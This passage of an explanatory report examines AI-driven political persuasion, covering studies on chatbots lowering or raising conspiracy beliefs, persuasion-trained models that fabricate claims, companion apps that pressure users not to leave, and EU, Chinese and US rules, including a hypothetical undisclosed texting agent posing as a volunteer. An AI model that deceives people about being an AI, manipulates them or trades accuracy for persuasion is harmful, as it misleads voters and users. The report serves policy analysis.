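A small campaign that has to buy its audience gains little from AI outreach, because most of the cost lies in finding people to talk to. At the prices in Chen and colleagues' advertising test, 10,000 conversations would cost $500 for the model and $36,300 for adverts. This weakens supporters' argument that AI outreach gives small organisations a capacity that only large ones could afford.

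A charity with a list of supporters is better placed, because it can already reach people who know it. AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers did in the expert trials, and a small charity usually can't hire professionals. However, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that in the UK, using a chatbot lowered several ratings more when the outreach was meant to inform than when it was meant to persuade. Civic groups that offer neutral information may therefore lose the most goodwill by using chatbots.

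### Better informed citizens and conspiracy beliefs

A chatbot can answer questions that no leaflet covers, at any hour and in the voter's language. It seems likely to inform people if its facts are right, as in the Denver transport election, where voters had almost no other information. But people in the expert trials felt as well informed by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones, so voters' satisfaction with a campaign's chatbot is not evidence that it informed them.

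The best evidence that AI persuasion can benefit the public comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to tell GPT-4 Turbo about the theory and their evidence for it. The model argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later, a longer-lasting effect than in the political trials. Boissin and co-authors later found that such conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human, which suggests that the arguments matter more than trust in machines.

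*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* found that GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it lowered it, depending on its instructions. People rated the chatbot that promoted the theory more highly than the one that debunked it, and trusted AI more after talking to it. A later conversation that corrected the claims reversed the increase in belief. These results support using chatbots to debunk conspiracy theories, but they don't justify accepting persuasive chatbots in general, because the benefit depends on who writes the instructions.

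### Power for rich users and model suppliers

Critics fear that AI persuasion will strengthen people who already have power. The evidence is mixed on whether it favors those with more money. A national party can afford to train a model to be more persuasive, unlike a lone activist, but this training adds little to commercial models that anyone can rent. A rich campaign's larger advantage is that it can buy more attention, as it could before AI.

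Powerful customers can also get different rules. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. It has published an example, an exception for foreign intelligence analysis that keeps the ban on disinformation campaigns. Outsiders can't check whether every contract keeps that ban, and US Special Operations Command has said it wants AI agents for influence operations.

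The concern about suppliers' power is harder to dismiss. When Anthropic dropped its rule on targeting voters, it changed what thousands of campaigns could do, and no legislature voted on the change. Competition limits this power because a campaign that OpenAI turns away can go to another supplier, and open-weight models limit it further. But both also make it harder for suppliers to stop deception. People who want companies to block fake personas have to accept that the same companies can decide which honest campaigns to serve.

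Suppliers also influence voters who consult their chatbots directly. Anthropic tests whether Claude gives opposing political views equal depth, and scored Opus 4.7 at 95% and Sonnet 4.6 at 96%. It published the method and data, so others can repeat the test. The score measures how evenly Claude treats opposing views, but not whether regular users' opinions shift over time. Equal access doesn't guarantee equal effects either, since every model Chen and colleagues tested was more persuasive when it argued the more liberal side.

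### Inaccuracy and lost trust

The levers study supports the complaint that persuasive models are inaccurate, but some models in the expert trials were more accurate than the human persuaders. The complaint applies more to particular models and instructions than to AI conversation in general. Buyers have little reason to act on it, since listeners rarely notice false claims. A campaign may still worry about bad press, but most of its conversations are private.

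AI can become less persuasive when people lose trust in it. In a study that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite, Di Giuseppe and Robison found that a model persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. If campaigns make chatbots seem partisan, people may also stop listening to the ones that correct conspiracy theories.

A campaign that uses a chatbot may make people less receptive to other campaigns too. People who read about the AI outreach were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact in general, presumably including contact from campaigns that send volunteers. A manager who compares only the agent's replies with its price will miss this effect, and each campaign has a reason to adopt the agent even if all of them end up with a more hostile audience. So far this is an inference from survey answers. Vendors could test it by checking whether people who received an AI's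 text are less likely to open the door to a canvasser a month later.

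## Laws and proposed rules

The law applies to a campaign whichever AI supplier it uses, while a company's rules bind only its own customers. Laws that affect AI persuasion regulate the technique, the use, what people are told about who is talking to them, or the model itself. The European Union regulates all four, mostly through its AI Act of 2024. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of the Act's duties.

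| EU rule | Regulates | Binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Technique | Sellers and users of the system | 2 February 2025 |
| Political advertising regulation | Use | Sponsors, advertising firms, publishers | 10 October 2025 |
| High-risk duties for systems meant to influence votes | Use | Mainly the provider | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI | Disclosure | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
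| Machine-readable marks on AI output | Disclosure | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Duties for the most powerful general-purpose models | Model | Developer | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

### Bans on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the AI Act bans a system only if it meets all of several conditions. The system must use deceptive techniques, purposefully manipulative techniques, or subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

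The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI can apply even when nobody intends the manipulation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques meant to change behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to a ban that also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, and systems that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour. The Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that learned manipulative tactics from its training data. A companion app that acts clingy when users say goodbye could therefore breach the ban even if its maker did not design it to do so.

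Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. It treats broader harm to society only as something that may compound these harms. A voter who likes a candidate four points more after a chat has suffered none of these harms, and the Commission also places "lawful persuasion" outside the ban. Keeping someone on a companion app for another 80 seconds wouldn't qualify either, though the Commission gives a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and puts them at risk of suicide as an example of significant harm.

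Consumer law has a lower threshold. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision, and the EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can mislead through its presentation. The chatbot that described rival books flatly might well violate the directive, although the price of a seven-dollar book falls well short of significant harm. But the directive covers only traders, so it does not apply to a political party whose chatbot leaves out the bad unemployment figures.

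National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone can complain to them. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and partly for that reason the Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly. They have been able to enforce it since August 2025, but a year after the ban took effect the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action. Changes the European Union made in 2026 may help. They gave the Commission's AI Office sole oversight of systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and of AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. The AI Office can inspect premises and order companies to give it access to their systems. A start-up that builds a texting agent on another company's model still answers to a national authority.

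China regulates emotional dependence more directly. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025, and final measures took effect in July 2026. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation and designing a service to create dependence. It also required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to let them leave when they asked. Replies like those De Freitas and colleagues recorded, in which the companion grabs the user's arm, would be hard to reconcile with the duty to let users leave, and regulators would not have to prove significant harm. But the measures apply only to companies that offer companionship to the public, so they do not protect against the state's own influence operations.

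The United States has no general ban on manipulative AI, and its clearest federal rule covers voice calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires consent for calls to mobile phones that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The rule applies whatever the message, and recipients of unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. The commission also fined the consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million. Political groups can still make a few such calls a month to a landline without consent, and the ruling doesn't cover text conversations.

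### Rules for systems meant to influence votes

The AI Act also classes some systems as high-risk, which makes them lawful but subject to extra duties. These include systems intended to influence election results or how people vote, unless voters never see the output. Recital 62 of the Act cites the risk of "undue external interference with the right to vote" as the reason.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies a chatbot that simulates political dialogue to win support for a candidate as high-risk, along with an app that matches voters with parties. It does not classify a tool that drafts slogans for a party to review and send out as high-risk. OpenAI's campaign rules draw a similar line between drafting and conversation. Under the EU's version, though, a party could probably have a model write thousands of different letters without the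 tool counting as high-risk, as long as staff review and send them.

The provider has to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible and register the system in an EU database. It may assess its own compliance without an outside inspector. These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. France elects a president in the spring of 2027, before the duties start. Systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. That may not take long in this business, but the exemption still gives vendors a reason to launch early.

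Whether a system falls into the category depends on its intended purpose, and most chatbots that people ask about politics have no political purpose. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, which analyses the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose chatbot stays outside the category if it has sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice. A chatbot without them may count as a voter advice tool. The organisation finds this point "buried in the drafting" and wants a clear rule. It also wants the Commission to cover software that analyses voter data when the results feed directly into messages to voters. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

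The EU's political advertising regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, already applies. It binds the sponsors and publishers of political adverts and the firms that prepare or deliver them. Each advert must carry a label and a notice that names the sponsor and gives the sum paid and any targeting used. Online advertisers can use personal data for targeting only if the person gave it directly and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, and they can't profile people by political opinion. Sponsors from outside the EU may not advertise in the three months before a vote. National authorities can fine offenders up to 6% of their annual income or turnover. Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU rather than comply. A general chatbot's answer to a voter's question is not an advert, so the regulation doesn't cover it, and the operators of a hidden network won't file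 a transparency notice.

### Duties to disclose an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that talk to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A campaign that uses a provider's system does not have this duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover. Authorities don't have to prove harm, so the rule is far easier to enforce than the Act's ban on manipulation.

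The Commission published guidelines on this duty in July 2026, shortly before the duty took effect. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) approved only their content and left formal adoption until the translations were ready. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated in November, now describes them as adopted.

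*Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, published by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains the guidelines. Users must be told unambiguously, at first contact, that they are dealing with an AI. A line in the terms of use doesn't count, and neither does "I am a digital assistant". If a user asks, the system has to say that it is an AI. The text sent to Wisconsin voters introduced its sender as a virtual assistant, a voluntary disclosure that would probably fall short in Slovenia.

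In the United States, the rules vary by state. California's 2019 bot law prohibits using an automated account to intentionally mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. California and New York also regulate companion chatbots, and both require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion isn't human. California requires three-hour reminders only for users the operator knows to be minors, and lets people injured by a violation sue. Neither state's companion law prohibits a chatbot from pleading with an adult to keep talking.

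State laws on AI in elections mostly cover fabricated images, video and audio. *State AI deepfake laws face first big test in 2026 midterm elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that 31 states had such laws by July 2026, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. The laws typically require a label on AI material and often let targeted candidates go to court. Michigan and Oregon exempt satire and parody, which leaves room for dispute over what qualifies. Oregon's secretary of state is investigating Jonathan Lockwood, a losing congressional candidate who posted unlabelled synthetic videos of his opponent. Lockwood calls the complaint "frivolous" and the law unconstitutional.

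### Free speech and federal attempts to override the states

In 2024 California passed a law that let people sue over deceptive AI content about candidates and required labels on parody. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with a fake Kamala Harris voice, challenged it in court. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025, ruling that the First Amendment protects even false political speech in most circumstances and that California could have used less restrictive means, such as counter-speech. The judge also objected to the size of the required label, which would have filled most of the screen in Kohls's video. The judge struck down a second California law, which made large platforms remove or label such content, because it conflicted with the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

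These rulings are a weaker precedent against chatbot disclosure laws than they might seem, because a parody loses its point if a label covers it, while an agent that texts "I'm an AI" can still make all the same arguments. Narrower laws are more likely to survive a court challenge. A law that also covered a volunteer who uses AI to polish a reply would be much harder to defend.

Congress has done little to replace the state laws. WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* (2025) recounts that Congress considered banning doctored photographs as early as 1912, after a conman circulated a fake picture of himself with President Taft. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bipartisan bill, had "yet to gain any traction" by June 2025, according to Spectrum News' *Campaign ad utilizes artificial intelligence, raise questions about 2026 impact* (2025).

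Federal politicians have put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives added a ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so they stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. Vendors have to guess which laws will last, and some state legislators may decide that passing a new one isn't worth the risk of a lawsuit.

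### Duties on the model's developer

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. Its signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code's definition of harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, by persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This is broader than the ban in Article 5, because it includes beliefs as well as decisions and doesn't require harm to any individual.

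A developer that hasn't signed must still meet the Act's requirements another way. The AI Office enforces them and can fine developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

The computing threshold misses the small models in the levers study. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, so

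6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. With a reward model, that Llama matched an older GPT-4o. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, and defines catastrophe by deaths and financial damage from causes such as weapons and cyberattacks, so mass persuasion would rarely qualify.

### One undisclosed agent in Wisconsin and in Slovenia

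Suppose a political group hires a vendor to text undecided voters before an election. A staff member sends the first message, signed "Anna, volunteer", and a model answers everyone who replies. Everything "Anna" writes is true but one-sided, and nobody mentions AI.

| Rule | Wisconsin | Slovenia |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation | None that fits | Unlikely to apply without significant harm |
| Duty to reveal the AI | None for text messages | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
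| Extra duties for vote-influencing systems | None | From 2 December 2027, if the system is new or significantly changed |
| Choosing voters by their politics | Lawful | Generally needs their explicit consent |

The group probably breaks no AI law in Wisconsin. The state's 2024 law requires a label on synthetic audio and video in political adverts, with a $1,000 penalty per violation, but "Anna" is only text. Federal limits on automatic dialling do apply to texts, but in 2021 the Supreme Court confined them to equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence, and the group is working from a list. Having a person send the first message gives the group further legal protection. The outcome is uncertain even in California, where the bot law forbids this kind of disguise. That law defines "online" by reference to public websites and apps, and the group's lawyers could argue that a private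 text message is neither.

The group might still lose its vendor. If the vendor built "Anna" on Claude, it has broken Anthropic's disclosure rule, so the contract protects the voter better than state law does.

In Slovenia, the vendor breaches Article 50 of the EU AI Act when the model first answers a voter. As the provider, the vendor is liable rather than the group, unless the group had the agent built and runs it under its own name. The deception probably doesn't breach Article 5, because although the voter has been fooled about who is writing, it would be hard to show that the resulting vote caused significant harm.

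European data protection law treats political opinions as specially protected data, and the advertising regulation restricts their use for targeting. A group in Slovenia that wanted to compile a file of undecided voters, as Defend Our Courts did in Wisconsin, would generally need each person's explicit consent. The texts would also need a notice naming the sponsor if they count as political advertising, as paid campaign messages normally do. The strictest limits on this programme in Europe therefore come from laws that would apply equally if Anna were a real volunteer.

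All of these rules would still apply if a foreign contractor ran "Anna" from abroad on an open-weight model, but the authorities might never be able to identify whom to fine.

### Would compulsory disclosure help?

The most common proposal is to require disclosure wherever it isn't already required. Disclosure seems unlikely to make AI much less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans, who read an AI-written message about a policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten participants believed them.

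That experiment used single messages, but the evidence from conversations is consistent with it. Voters in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their views. Labels made no significant difference in the book experiment either. They may also not protect people from fabricated video. Jenkins describes an advert in Kentucky that showed Representative Thomas Massie in a "throuple" with two Democrats. It carried a notice that it was satire made with AI. Massie still called it "very effective on the Boomers", though he lost the primary and isn't a neutral judge of why.

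Disclosure is still worth having for other reasons. It lets people decide whether to argue with a machine, and many participants in the study by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch thought the practice improper. A disclosure rule is also simple for authorities to check, since they only have to message the agent and ask whether it is a machine.

Free speech lawyers object that a duty to say "this is an AI" would force political speakers to make a statement. In 1995 the US Supreme Court upheld the right to hand out anonymous campaign leaflets, but in 2010 it upheld, by eight votes to one, a requirement that political adverts name their sponsor. The AI disclosure is a lighter requirement, because the author can stay anonymous.

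### Audits and limits on training

Olejnik (2026) argues in *Weaponising AI* that safeguards should use "auditing and policy constraints" to target coordinated fake conversations and the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. An auditor could measure how often a system trained to persuade makes things up, how often it manipulates people, and how persuasive it is compared with an ordinary version of the same model.

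The last of these takes a trial. When adapted to detect a difference of d points between two groups, the earlier rule of thumb gives n ≈ 16 × s² ÷ d² people in each, where s is the typical spread of opinions. With a spread of 25 points and a difference of 3, that is 16 × 625 ÷ 9, or about 1,100 per group. Paying 2,200 people £12 an hour for a quarter of an hour would cost about £6,600, before fees and staff. A developer and most vendors could easily afford this. Checking accuracy costs even less, since a model can do a first pass and people can check a sample.

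The objection to requiring official approval of political chatbots before release is that it is censorship, and a ruling party might abuse that power. An auditor who only publishes a chatbot's accuracy rate, and leaves the decision to voters and journalists, avoids most of that problem. People could still avoid an audit by running open models on their own computers.

A stricter proposal would limit the training itself, for instance by forbidding developers to reward a model for changing people's opinions. The levers study suggests that such a limit would leave most of the persuasive effect in place, since ordinary post-training and a one-paragraph prompt each made commercial models more persuasive than persuasion training did. The limit would also restrict useful systems, such as a chatbot trained to persuade people to quit smoking or stop believing conspiracy theories.

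Lawmakers could instead regulate what the training rewards. They could require anyone who rewards a model for changing opinions to also penalise misconduct such as fabrication, as Wei and colleagues did. This rule would place little burden on honest developers and would not restrict the arguments themselves. It would be difficult to enforce on private computers, but for now the companies that sell training services could check for compliance. Even the open-weight models in the levers study relied on such services. These checks will probably matter less as open models improve.

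### Proof of identity and incident reports

Disclosure rules don't stop people who lie about who they are, so some proposals would make platforms verify their users. Adler and co-authors (2024) suggest "personhood credentials" that would let someone prove to a website that they are a real person without giving their name. Each person could hold only one credential, so an operator would need a thousand people to run a thousand fake accounts.

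Requiring a credential to post would make an operation like the Malaysian one considerably more expensive. It wouldn't stop sellers who pay real Reddit users to recommend a product, and a market in rented credentials would probably appear. The free speech objection is also strongest here, because dissidents and whistleblowers rely on anonymity, and a state that issues the credentials could refuse them to its critics. Using several independent issuers would reduce that risk, as would letting people post without a credential but labelling them unverified. In the United States, a scheme that a platform adopts voluntarily raises fewer constitutional problems than one imposed by law.

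Of the possible rules, compulsory incident reporting restricts speech least. Developers already have to report serious incidents in the EU and California, but the definitions focus on deaths, serious injury and damage to infrastructure. An influence operation could run for months without meeting these definitions, although the EU's also includes breaches of fundamental rights. The public therefore depends on what OpenAI and Anthropic choose to publish about such operations. A rule could require developers to report every confirmed operation to a public authority and to one another, as OpenAI did voluntarily with the Kenyan network.

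A law requiring AI developers to report influence operations would need to define carefully when they must report. If they had to report every suspicion, they would also give the authorities the names of honest campaigners, and in some countries those authorities run influence operations themselves. Most of the benefit would remain if companies reported only accounts they had closed for deception and withheld users' names unless a court ordered their release.
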